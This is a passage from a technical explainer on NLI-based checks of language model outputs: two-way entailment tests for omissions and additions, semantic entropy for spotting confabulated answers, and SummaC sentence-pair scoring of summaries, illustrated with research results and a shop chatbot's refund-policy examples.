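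In the paper's example, the record lists Blue Spice as a pub and its area as riverside. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Omission |
| The text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Pass |
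| Both facts | The text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Addition |

Testing the facts one at a time shows which one is missing. The check for additions gives only one verdict on the whole text, so it doesn't show that the words about kids are the problem.

The text doesn't indicate whether Blue Spice is a pub, so the correct label for the first hypothesis is neutral. The model instead gave contradiction a probability of 0.87, perhaps because it associates pubs with adults. It made the same mistake in the other direction, since nothing in the record rules out children. A tester who trusted the contradiction label would wrongly report that the description rules out Blue Spice being a pub. The two-way test avoids this mistake because it treats neutral and contradiction alike and uses the direction of the failed test to tell an omission from an addition. A refund check that uses the two labels to tell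 a missing limit from a wrong one could still confuse them.

The two-way test has no separate result for a wrong value. If the text put Blue Spice in the city centre, it would fail to entail the riverside fact, and the record would fail to entail the text. The test would report an omission and an addition, as it would for a text that left out the location and invented something about parking. Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, trained a classifier with a separate label for value errors. They made its training examples by damaging correct texts, for instance by deleting the shortest sentence to create an omission or swapping in another value from the record to create a value error.

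### Results in 2020

Dušek and Kasner compared their test with three kinds of reference labels. For the main E2E experiment, they used a script that searches for each fact using hand-written patterns. They used crowdworkers' ratings for WebNLG and expert labels for two smaller E2E sets. The table shows how often the test agreed with the reference on whether a text was correct.

| Texts | Reference | Custom templates | Crude template |
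|---|---|---|---|
| E2E, 13,230 outputs of 21 systems | Script | 93.3% | 87.4% |
| WebNLG, 2,230 outputs of 10 systems | Crowd ratings | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| E2E, 400 outputs of one system, TGen | Experts | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| E2E, 200 human-written texts | Experts | 70.0% | 64.0% |

On the main E2E set, agreement was still 91.1% when the test also had to classify errors as omissions, additions or both.

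The crude template mostly caused false alarms. The published rates imply that 38 of the 400 TGen outputs contained errors. With custom templates, the test caught 36 of them and wrongly flagged 7 good texts. With the crude template, which changed only the wording of the hypotheses, it caught 37 and wrongly flagged 66, so almost two-thirds of its flags were wrong.

Custom templates made little difference on WebNLG because many of them were poor. The template for nationality, "X was Y," works for "French" but also produced "René Goscinny was French people." Another template turned a fact about a novel into "One of the languages of Aenir is English language," and the test then flagged the correct text "aenir is written in english" as an addition. A tester who generates hypotheses automatically should therefore read them before using them.

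The test was less accurate on human-written text, with a balanced accuracy of 69% compared with 96% on the TGen outputs. Experts found errors in 80 of the 200 human-written texts (a count again worked back from the published rates). The test caught 50 of these and wrongly flagged 30 of the 120 good texts. Accuracy fell mainly because people phrase the same fact in many more ways than TGen did. One unreliable value in the data, which records whether the place is a restaurant, also contributed. Without it, accuracy on the human-written texts was 76.5%. Today's language models probably write more like people than like TGen, so the lower figures are the better guide to how an untuned NLI model would do on their output.

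Garneau and Lamontagne (2021), in *Trainable Ranking Models to Evaluate the Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Neural Generator*, found a similar gap on WebNLG. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the human-written texts an average of 0.92, while their average NLI score was 0.73. When the researchers averaged the scores for each of ten text sources, the NLI averages correlated at 0.92 with the human ones. For single texts, the correlation was only 0.59, so the test was much better at comparing the accuracy of systems than at judging single descriptions.

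### Who was right when they disagreed

Dušek and Kasner also re-examined 100 disagreements from each dataset. On WebNLG, their test was right in 42 cases and the crowdworkers in 51, with the rest unclear or wrong on both sides. The crowdworkers tended to mark down accurate texts that were badly written. On E2E, the test was right in 45 cases and the script in 34. (The published E2E counts add up to 97, not 100.) The script had no pattern for "for all the family," for example, so it reported that a text with that phrase failed to call the restaurant family-friendly.

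They conclude that the test is probably more accurate than its scores in the table. If their WebNLG sample is typical, giving the test credit for the disagreements it got right would raise its accuracy from 77.5% to about 87%. This estimate is generous, because they were judging their own method and checked only the cases where the test and the crowdworkers disagreed, so a mistake made by both still counts as a success.

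The most common disagreement on E2E, in 40 of the 100 cases, was about how to interpret a value. One text described a restaurant as "adult only" because it was listed as not family-friendly. This is acceptable under the dataset's convention, but the NLI model labelled it an addition. The label is defensible, since a restaurant can be a bad choice for families without banning children. The model also rejected "cheap" for a price range of less than £20. Whoever writes the requirement has to decide whether such wording is acceptable and, if it is, can add "X is cheap" as an alternative hypothesis.

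### When the output may choose its content

The two-way test is fair only if the task leaves no choice about which content to include. Dušek and Kasner state this condition, and Garneau and Lamontagne give one example that meets it and one that doesn't. A plain-language description of a court record should cover the whole record and nothing else, so that the public gets a true picture of the case. A report on a basketball game should include only the highlights, so most of the omissions the test finds in it are appropriate.

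Most requirements on chatbots are closer to the basketball report. Suppose a shop's policy page lists four rules: refunds end after 30 days, customers need a receipt, sale items can't be returned, and the money goes back to the original card. A customer asks how long she has to return her boots, and the requirement is "state the refund limit." The chatbot replies, "Refunds end after 30 days, so there's no rush. I hope your next pair fits better!" If the record is the whole policy page, the two-way test finds three omissions and an addition, even though the reply is what the shop wanted. Using only the refund limit as the record removes the omissions but not the addition, because the limit doesn't entail anything about the next pair of boots.

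Dušek and Kasner suggest two ways to handle such cases. If the system chooses its content freely, the tester can check for additions only. If the facts it has chosen are listed explicitly, the tester can run both checks against that list. For the shop, a mixture makes more sense. The tester should check for omissions against the required facts only. The check for additions should use all the information the reply may draw on, including the customer's message, and skip sentences that make no claim about the shop. The reply about boots then passes, but one that promises free return postage still fails.

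If a test checks only for additions, a text can pass by saying very little. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) addresses this problem in an evaluation where four of the five domains involve summarisation. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked errors in what each text said and also checked how much of the content it covered.

Additions also differ in how much harm they do. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the example of a hotel whose record lists a moderate price range. A reply that calls the price range high contradicts the record, but one that adds "in San Diego" might be true and even useful. Both fail the check for additions. According to the survey, people who build data-to-text systems tolerate very little unsupported content, while those who build dialogue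 systems tolerate more because they also want engaging conversations.

### Additions are harder to find than omissions

Newer checkers still test the two directions separately. For example, *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) gives an LLM judge one prompt for omissions and another for additions. Additions are harder to find because the checker has to work out what the text claims, whereas for omissions it has a list of facts to go through.

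Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (*XQDT*, 2026) ran the NLI test on E2E texts that people had labelled as missing a fact or containing an added one. It caught 90% of the texts with missing facts but only 33% of those with additions. Its flags were right 68% of the time for missing facts and 31% of the time for additions. No other method they tried was better at balancing catching additions with avoiding false flags. Three open models prompted as judges caught at least 80% of the texts with additions, but fewer than 5% of their flags were right.

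Unreliable labels partly explain these poor results. Annotators' agreement on whether a text contained an addition was 0.10, barely above chance. The labels also appear to come from the crowdsourced evaluation that Dušek and Kasner had avoided because it overestimated the number of errors.

On WebNLG texts with more careful human scores, other models now agree with those scores more closely than the NLI test does. The NLI test's scores correlated at 0.73 with the human scores for both unsupported content and coverage. GPT-5.1, prompted as a judge, reached 0.81 for unsupported content and 0.77 for coverage. The best model that Efimov-Zhang and her co-authors trained for the task, which has 8 billion parameters, reached 0.89 on both.

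Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, found an even larger difference between the detection of omissions and additions. They asked two recent LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, about each fact in the record separately. An older model, T5-large, had left out at least one fact in 11 of 110 texts, and the judges caught 10 and 9 of these, respectively. Naming the fact in each question may have helped, since LLM judges often overlook what is absent from a long document. For additions, the judges answered a general question about unsupported facts. Human annotators had found plausible but unsupported details in 12 of the texts by T5-large and a newer model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, and the judges flagged only one of the 12.

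These counts are small, and one of the two annotators could see the judges' explanations, which may have made the judges look better than they were. Nemotron-3-Ultra left out a fact in only one of its 110 texts and added unsupported details in nine. If other recent models behave similarly, their most common error is adding unsupported details, which is also the error these judges are worst at finding.

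### HAIMEDA: separate reports of missing and unsupported claims

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) built two-way testing into HAIMEDA, a system that helps a German expert write reports on damaged medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. The expert is legally bound to keep the case data confidential, so the whole system runs on a local computer. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 899 old reports, drafts the text.

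First, before the model writes anything, a logic program checks whether the input contains enough information for the chapter. For a description of the damage, for example, it requires the device's category, plus either its type and serial number or a description of the damage and the party concerned. If the required information is incomplete, the system doesn't generate the chapter.

After the model writes the chapter, HAIMEDA extracts dates, numbers, identifiers, key phrases and longer statements from both the input and the draft, and compares them in both directions. It flags input items absent from the draft as missing, and draft items unsupported by the input as possible hallucinations. The all-and-only condition is less of a problem here because the expert decides what to correct and can ignore a flagged omission that was a sensible choice.

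Instead of an NLI model, HAIMEDA uses pattern matching to compare dates, numbers and identifiers, so it can match the same date written as 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024. For statements, it combines five similarity measures based on shared words and on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Similarity is a weaker test than entailment. "The pump failed before delivery" and "The pump failed after delivery" are very similar, but confusing them in a report could put the blame on the wrong company.

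Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each component 100 times, using authentic statements, statements with planted errors and versions with important information removed.

| What HAIMEDA checks | Unsupported content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Required input, before writing | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | 72% | 65% |

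The 100% figure applies only to required fields that are empty before the model starts writing, which are much easier to detect than gaps in prose. Missing statements were the hardest to detect. HAIMEDA detects them by the lack of a close match in the draft, but a sentence on a related subject can be similar enough to hide the gap. An entailment test on each input statement might do better, but the paper doesn't compare the two methods.

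The expert also timed three reports written with HAIMEDA and three written without it. With HAIMEDA, total working time fell by 30%. Writing time fell by half and research time by a third, but the final review took twice as long. Six reports by one person are weak evidence for the exact figures. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so it's unclear how much of the extra review time was spent on false alarms.

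## Comparing answers: mutual entailment as a test of the same meaning

If two sentences each entail the other, they mean the same thing. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" pass this test, which researchers call bidirectional or mutual entailment. Like the restaurant test, it checks entailment in both directions, but it usually compares two outputs instead of an output and a record. The idea has a long history in linguistics and became common in work on language models through semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, developed it further.

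We compare answers to find ones that a model has made up. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, depending only on chance. Farquhar and colleagues call such arbitrary errors confabulations. We can detect them by asking the question several times and checking whether the answers agree. The same answer can have many wordings, so the program has to compare meanings.

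### From sampled answers to a score

The method has six steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Both teams usually took ten answers.
2. Put the question in front of each answer. "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing, but after "What is the capital of France?" it does.
3. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
4. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster, in both directions. If the NLI model labels both directions as entailment, the answer joins that cluster.
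5. If the answer matches no cluster, start a new one. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the remaining answers.
6. Compute the entropy of the clusters.

The formula for the last step is SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability of cluster c and the sum runs over all clusters. One way to get p(c) is to add the probabilities the language model assigned to the answers in the cluster, then rescale so that the cluster probabilities sum to 1. The other is to use the share of answers that fell into the cluster. This "discrete" version needs no access to the model's internals, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well.

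For example, suppose a customer asks, "How long do I have to return a coat?" and the shop's chatbot gives five answers.

| Answer | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "30 days." | Nothing | Starts cluster A |
| 2. "You have 30 days to return it." | 1 | Joins A |
| 3. "You have 60 days." | 1 | Starts cluster B |
| 4. "You can return a coat for 30 days." | 1 | Joins A |
| 5. "You have two weeks." | 1 and 3 | Starts cluster C |

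The clusters have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing, and ln 5 = 1.61 if each meant something different.

Answer 3 shows why the test needs both directions. A customer who has 60 days also has 30, so an NLI model could reasonably classify answer 3 as entailing answer 1. But answer 1 doesn't entail answer 3, because having 30 days doesn't mean having 60.

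### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from 2022, using about 8,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA) and about 8,000 questions on passages given to the model (CoQA). They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

Semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Length-adjusted entropy based only on wording scored 0.80 and 0.75, so the clustering added less than 0.03. Farquhar and colleagues found a larger benefit with newer models and full-sentence answers. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 and the wording-based version averaged 0.69.

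Kuhn's team also checked the equivalence test against 300 hand-labelled cases from each dataset. It was right in 92.7% of the TriviaQA cases and about 95% of the CoQA cases. When they made the sampling much more random, many answers became nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and the test's accuracy fell to 61% on 100 cases.

Sometimes the test is right that two answers differ in meaning but is too strict for the purpose. One question in the Nature paper was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered "in 1998" once and "on 1 October 1998" twice. The date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers ended up in separate clusters and the method wrongly flagged a confabulation.

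Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule for facts taken from biographies, because their NLI model missed some equivalent answers. Two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "1998" and "1 October 1998" match.

### Later tests and replacements for the NLI model

Newer results differ on how well NLI models recognise equivalent answers. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025), a person sorted GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 questions by meaning. Where the answers to a question had several meanings, an NLI model agreed with the person on 85% of pairs, and an LLM judge agreed on 84%. Where all the answers meant the same, the NLI model agreed on 89% and the LLM judge on 80%. The cheaper NLI model was therefore at least as good, even though it wasn't given the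 question.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, chose harder pairs. They collected 1,000 pairs in which both answers were correct but one was much longer, for instance "It is Paris" next to a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. The NLI test gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29, when the correct score was 1. The harder pairs probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. The result also suggests that the test will do worse on chatbots whose replies vary a lot in length.

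They then reran semantic entropy on six open models, three of which answered questions about images. Its AUROC averaged 0.61 and was 0.58 on TriviaQA, far below the 0.83 reported in 2023. When they replaced the NLI model with their own encoder, the average rose to 0.73 and the TriviaQA score to 0.84. The encoder turns the question and one answer into a single embedding, and two answers go in the same cluster if their embeddings are similar enough. It is about thirty times faster than the NLI model because it processes each answer once instead of processing every pair.

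The encoder's training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "Name a continent on Earth" (an example from McCabe and colleagues), which has seven correct answers. Semantic entropy has the same problem, since a model that names a different continent each time gets a high entropy score without making a mistake. Many requirements on chatbots, such as "suggest a gift", also allow different good answers.

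McCabe and colleagues also found that ten samples tend to miss rare meanings, which makes the discrete score too low. One correction uses a formula from ecology for estimating how many species haven't been seen. If n answers form k clusters, f of which contain a single answer, the estimated number of meanings is kn/(n − f). In the coat example, this gives 3 × 5/(5 − 2) = 5, so there may be two meanings that haven't appeared yet. Five answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the chatbot is probably less consistent than its three clusters suggest.

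Other researchers have replaced the NLI model with a language model. For most of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and both answers and asked it whether one answer entailed the other. OpenAI has since retired that model, so McCabe and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead.

When a language model compares the answers, the prompt determines what counts as the same meaning. *VISTA* (2026) uses a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and prompts it to ignore differences in detail and compare only the "core claim" of each answer. This would probably put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in one cluster. It might also treat "You can return it for 30 days" as equivalent to "You can return it for 30 days if you have the receipt", even though the receipt condition would matter to a shop.

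### Why the order of the answers can matter

In logic, mutual entailment is transitive. If A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. This is why the algorithm compares a new answer with only one member of each cluster. But an NLI model's labels aren't always transitive, partly because it makes mistakes and partly because it learned a reader's loose standard for what follows from a text. The differences between A and B and between B and C can each be too small to change the label, yet add up to a large difference between A and C.

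Suppose the chatbot gives these three answers:

- A: "You have 30 days to return it."
- B: "You have about a month to return it."
- C: "You have 31 days to return it."

The order in which answers arrive can change the entropy, even when the answers and the labels stay the same. An NLI model might match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If the answers arrive in the order A, B, C, then B joins A's cluster. The algorithm compares C only with A, the cluster's first member, so C starts a new cluster. The entropy of the two clusters is 0.64. If B arrives first, A and C both join its cluster, and the entropy is 0.

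Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order of comparison can affect the clusters, but say they rarely saw unclear cases when they inspected the output. Unclear cases may be more common in longer replies, since short trivia answers are mostly names and dates.

No grouping can fit all three labels in the example, so any remedy must overrule one. *VISTA* compares every pair and puts answers in the same cluster if a chain of matches connects them. The order then makes no difference, but A and C always end up together even though the model labelled them as different. *HEDGE* (2025) also merges chains, with a filter to keep contradictory answers apart. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) adds a claim to a cluster if it matches any one member, then breaks up the larger clusters. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses spectral clustering,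 which divides the answers using all the pairwise labels at once and should reduce the effect of a single wrong label.

The looser rule from the biography experiment isn't transitive even if every label is correct. "In 1998" matches both "on 1 October 1998" and "on 5 March 1998", but those two dates contradict each other.

### The same relative to which question?

Two texts can give the same answer to one question and different answers to another. Canby and colleagues made this point for single sentences with the example of Jack in the park, and they also built a test with longer texts for a task they call query-conditioned NLI. In one item, a Wikipedia biography of Lanny Flaherty and a biography written by a language model both call him an actor, but the first says he was born in 1942 and the second says 1949. The correct label is therefore entailment for "What is Lanny Flaherty's profession?"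 and non-entailment for "When was Lanny Flaherty born?"

The researchers adapted four existing datasets with GPT-4o and checked a sample of the labels by hand. They then tested five GPT and Gemini models from 2024 or earlier with and without the question, giving each model a few solved examples. The table shows average balanced accuracy.

| Texts compared | Labels found correct | With the question | Without it |
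|---|---|---|---|
| Two biographies | 84% | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Two invented scenes based on photo captions | 76% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Source passages and a model's answer | 82% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Two opinions on a yes-or-no question | 94% | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The question matters most for the biographies, where each pair comes with 28 questions on average and the right label varies with the question. It matters less when a text was written to answer that one question, as the model's answers were. The biography score may be close to the best possible, because about one in six labels was wrong. The opinions have much better labels and still produced the lowest score, so that weakness is in the models, though newer ones may do better.

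They also tried answering the question from each text and then comparing only the answers. This scored 0.74 on the biographies, compared with 0.80 for the direct method. In their example of how this can fail, both texts are about the same winner of a race, but the first step returns "the only girl in the class" from one and "Charlotte" from the other. The second step compares these answers without the text that says Charlotte is the only girl in the class.

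Semantic entropy also includes the question, but only to give short answers context. The NLI model still compares everything in the two texts, so it treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers even if the customer only wanted the year. A tester who compares a chatbot's replies before and after an update should therefore ask about one point at a time. The replies may give the same refund limit but different advice on receipts, and a single label for the whole pair would hide this.

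### When a requirement needs both directions

Mutual entailment is the right test when the output is supposed to restate a requirement. Suppose a shop asks a language model to put this policy into plain English: "Customers need a receipt and the original packaging." If the model writes "You need a receipt", the policy entails the new version, but the new version omits the packaging condition. If the model writes "You need a receipt, the original packaging and photo ID", the new version entails the policy but adds a requirement for ID. Testing entailment in only one direction would miss one of these errors, so both directions are needed.

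Because the labels aren't transitive, the tester should compare every restatement with the original policy. A company might rewrite a legal text as a staff guide and then rewrite the guide as instructions for a chatbot. Each version could pass against the one before it, as A, B and C did, while the limit changes from 30 days to 31. Where that difference matters, someone can translate both versions into formulas, and a logic solver can then determine exactly whether they are equivalent.

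Mutual entailment is too strict for most requirements on replies, because they specify content that a reply must include but allow other content too. The table shows three replies tested against the requirement to say that refunds end after 30 days, so the hypothesis is "Refunds end after 30 days."

| Reply | Reply entails hypothesis | Hypothesis entails reply | Mutual entailment | Correct verdict |
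|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We give no refunds after 30 days, but we do until then." | Yes | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| "Refunds end after 30 days. Please bring your receipt." | Yes | No | Fail | Pass |
| "Refunds end after a certain time." | No | Yes | Fail | Fail |

The second reply fails only because it mentions the receipt, much as the reply about boots failed the two-way test. Testing whether the reply entails the hypothesis gives the correct verdict in all three rows.

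Farquhar's looser rule would be a poor compromise because it passes the third reply as well as the second. The hypothesis entails the vague third reply, and neither contradicts the other. The rule treats the two directions of entailment as interchangeable, which makes sense when comparing two answers of equal standing, but in a requirement check only entailment from the reply to the hypothesis counts.

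### Consistent answers can all break the requirement

Semantic entropy compares a model's answers with each other, whereas a requirement check compares each answer with the requirement, so the two can give opposite results. If the chatbot's instructions contain an old policy page, it may say "60 days" in all ten replies. The entropy is then 0, but every reply breaks the 30-day requirement. Another chatbot might state the correct limit ten times and add a different tip each time. Its replies could form ten clusters, giving the maximum entropy of 2.30, though all ten meet the requirement.

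Farquhar, one of the inventors of semantic entropy, acknowledged the first of these problems in a University of Oxford statement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models often repeat with confidence. The method separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58.

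Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied questions on which a model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same, according to the mutual entailment test. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors where the samples varied. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since entropy can't be high when all the answers share one cluster. More worryingly, these consistent errors didn't become rarer in larger models, while the inconsistent ones did.

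Reasoning before answering seems to make errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model, which can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, on five sets of maths, science and general knowledge problems. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model reasoned first. For the smaller model on one maths set, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made errors much less common, but comparing answers was less likely to reveal the errors that remained.

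A second model can help, because different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when one model made a consistent error, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But some requirements are easy for several models to misread in the same way. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested four coding agents several times on each of 50 programming tasks. Llama 4 was consistent but wrong on 33 tasks and GPT-5 on 19, and on seven tasks, at least three of the four agents consistently failed.

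If the tester knows what the reply should contain, it is better to sample several replies, test each one against the requirement and report the share that pass. Comparing the replies is more useful when the tester can't write down the right answer in advance. For example, if the requirement is "name the drug's target correctly", a tester who doesn't know the target has no hypothesis to test. But if half the replies give G12C and half give G12D, at least half must be wrong.

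## News summaries: splitting long texts into sentence pairs

The restaurant descriptions and trivia answers were mostly a sentence or two long. News articles are much longer, about 33 sentences on average in one common test set, while NLI models are trained mainly on single-sentence premises. A news summary must contain only claims that the article supports, so the article is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, found a simple way to run this test with an ordinary NLI model. They split both texts into sentences, tested every pair and then combined the scores, which is called aggregation.

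Language models still write summaries that need checking. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard of hallucination rates in models' summaries. The latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had rates from 6.5% to 19.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%.

### Why the first attempts failed

In 2019, Falke and colleagues used an NLI model to rank several summaries of the same article, hoping the top one would be the most faithful. According to Laban and colleagues, this ranking could increase the number of errors. In 2020, Kryściński and colleagues reported that an off-the-shelf NLI model correctly judged whether a summary was consistent with its article only 52% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

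Kryściński's team responded by making new training data, called FactCC. They altered accurate summaries using rules, some of which kept the meaning (such as paraphrasing) and some of which changed it (such as adding a negation). They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of altered summary apart. In the later comparison by Laban and colleagues, this classifier had a balanced accuracy of 75.9% on FactCC's own test summaries but averaged only 62.8% over six datasets, probably because summarisers' errors are too different from the ones the rules produce.

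Laban's team thought the main problem was that the articles were longer than the texts in the NLI models' training pairs. In their example, a four-sentence article has a three-sentence summary, and the article doesn't support the summary's last sentence. A good NLI model gave a 0.91 probability of entailment when it compared the full texts, but found no support for the last summary sentence when it compared one sentence from each text at a time. In pilot experiments, NLI models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more.

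The early models were also weak. Falke's team used a design that predates the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. When Laban's team tested a model with the older design in their own sentence-pair method, it scored 56.9%, while a transformer trained on the same photo captions scored 66.6%. Splitting the texts would therefore not have been enough to make the 2019 experiment succeed.

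### The score matrix

The method starts with a table of entailment probabilities, with a row for each article sentence and a column for each summary sentence. These are the scores for the example:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
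| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of the method, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot"), needs no further training. It takes the highest score in each column and then averages these:

score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Here Eᵢⱼ is the probability that article sentence i entails summary sentence j, and N is the number of summary sentences. The example scores (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, it would score 0.985.

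The rule takes the maximum over the article because one article sentence is enough to support a summary sentence, and most of the article is unrelated to it. Averaging instead lowered balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 62.8%.

The mean over the summary is harder to justify because it dilutes errors. If nine sentences of a summary score 0.98 and one invented sentence scores 0.04, the mean is 0.89, which looks fairly safe. Taking the minimum would expose the invented sentence, but it did worse than the mean in the experiments, at 68.8%, probably because a single mistake by the NLI model can fail a whole summary. If the model misses the support for 5% of good sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will miss at least one in 40% of good ten-sentence summaries.

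The maximum has a similar problem with long articles, because every extra article sentence is another chance for the model to give an unsupported summary sentence a high score. Suppose the model mistakenly gives high scores to 1% of unrelated pairs. An invented summary sentence then has a 28% chance of getting at least one high score when the article has 33 sentences (1 − 0.99³³), and an 87% chance when it has 200. These figures are only illustrative, because real mistakes aren't independent, but they show why a threshold that works on short articles may be too low for long ones.

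The second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the scores in a column so that one stray high score matters less. It counts how many scores fall into each of a set of bins. With five equal bins, the first column of the example becomes 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, since two scores are below 0.2, one is between 0.4 and 0.6, and one is above 0.8. The model multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the results to score that summary sentence, then averages the sentence scores as before. The real version has 50 bins, and Laban's team trained the weights on 10,000 of FactCC's synthetic examples.

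SummaC-Conv is more accurate than taking the maximum score, but its results are harder to interpret because it groups the scores into bins that don't record which article sentence each score came from. The maximum can be traced back to the article sentence that best supports each summary sentence.

### Results in 2021

Laban and colleagues combined six datasets of summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. The share of consistent summaries varied from 6.6% to 90.6%, so they scored methods by balanced accuracy. SummaC-Conv averaged 74.4% and SummaC-ZS 72.1%. The best earlier method, QuestEval, scored 69.4%. It generates questions from the summary and the article and compares the answers found in each. SummaC-Conv processed 433 articles a minute on one graphics card, compared with 23 for QuestEval.

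The 74.4% was a record in 2021, but a tester might not reach it on a new kind of text. Laban's team chose a separate threshold for each dataset using labelled examples, which a tester may not have. Scores also ranged from 89.5% on FactCC's summaries to 62.7% on a dataset called Polytope. Polytope counts omissions as errors, and a test with the article as the premise can't detect them. QuestEval scored higher on Polytope (70.3%), perhaps because some of its questions come from the article.

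The team also tested different ways of splitting the texts. The table shows the balanced accuracy of SummaC-ZS with two NLI models, one trained on MultiNLI alone and the other on both MultiNLI and VitaminC. In VitaminC, small changes to a passage of evidence change whether it supports a claim.

| Article split into | Summary split into | MultiNLI | MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not split | Not split | 56.4% | 72.1% |
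| Not split | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Pairs of sentences | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Single sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Single sentences | Not split | 58.7% | 68.4% |

Splitting both texts into sentences raised the first model's score by 14 points, which fits the diagnosis of a length mismatch. It made no difference for the second model, which did best when the article was left whole and only the summary was split. So NLI models can handle a whole news article if they have the right training, though the two models also differ in architecture, which may explain part of the gap. Laban's team still recommend splitting both texts, since the learned version scored 74.4% that way with the second model, but the simple version's results give little support for this advice when the NLI model is good.

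The last row pairs one article sentence with a whole summary, which is best avoided because a single sentence rarely supports everything in a summary. The pieces of the premise should be at least as large as the hypothesis.

### A long output and a short requirement

In a requirement check, the long text is the output, so it becomes the premise. The score matrix has a row for each sentence of the output and a column for each requirement. With a single requirement, the matrix has one column, and the highest score in it shows whether any sentence of the output states the required content.

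If there are several requirements, the tester should give each one its own verdict instead of averaging their scores. A health assistant that meets two requirements out of three would average about 0.67 whether it left out the clinic's opening hours or the advice to call an ambulance.

The maximum also suits prohibitions, because a single sentence that gives a dose breaks the rule "never give a dose." But longer replies are again more likely to produce a stray high score, which causes a false alarm if the requirement is a prohibition and hides an omission if it is something the reply must state. A tester should therefore set the threshold using replies about as long as the chatbot's real ones.

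### When a later sentence contradicts an earlier one

Using the maximum can also pass a reply that contradicts itself. Suppose a chatbot is required to say that refunds end after 30 days, and its reply has four sentences. The probabilities are invented.

| Sentence in the reply | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for asking about your coat." | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
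| "We give refunds for 30 days after purchase and none after that." | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
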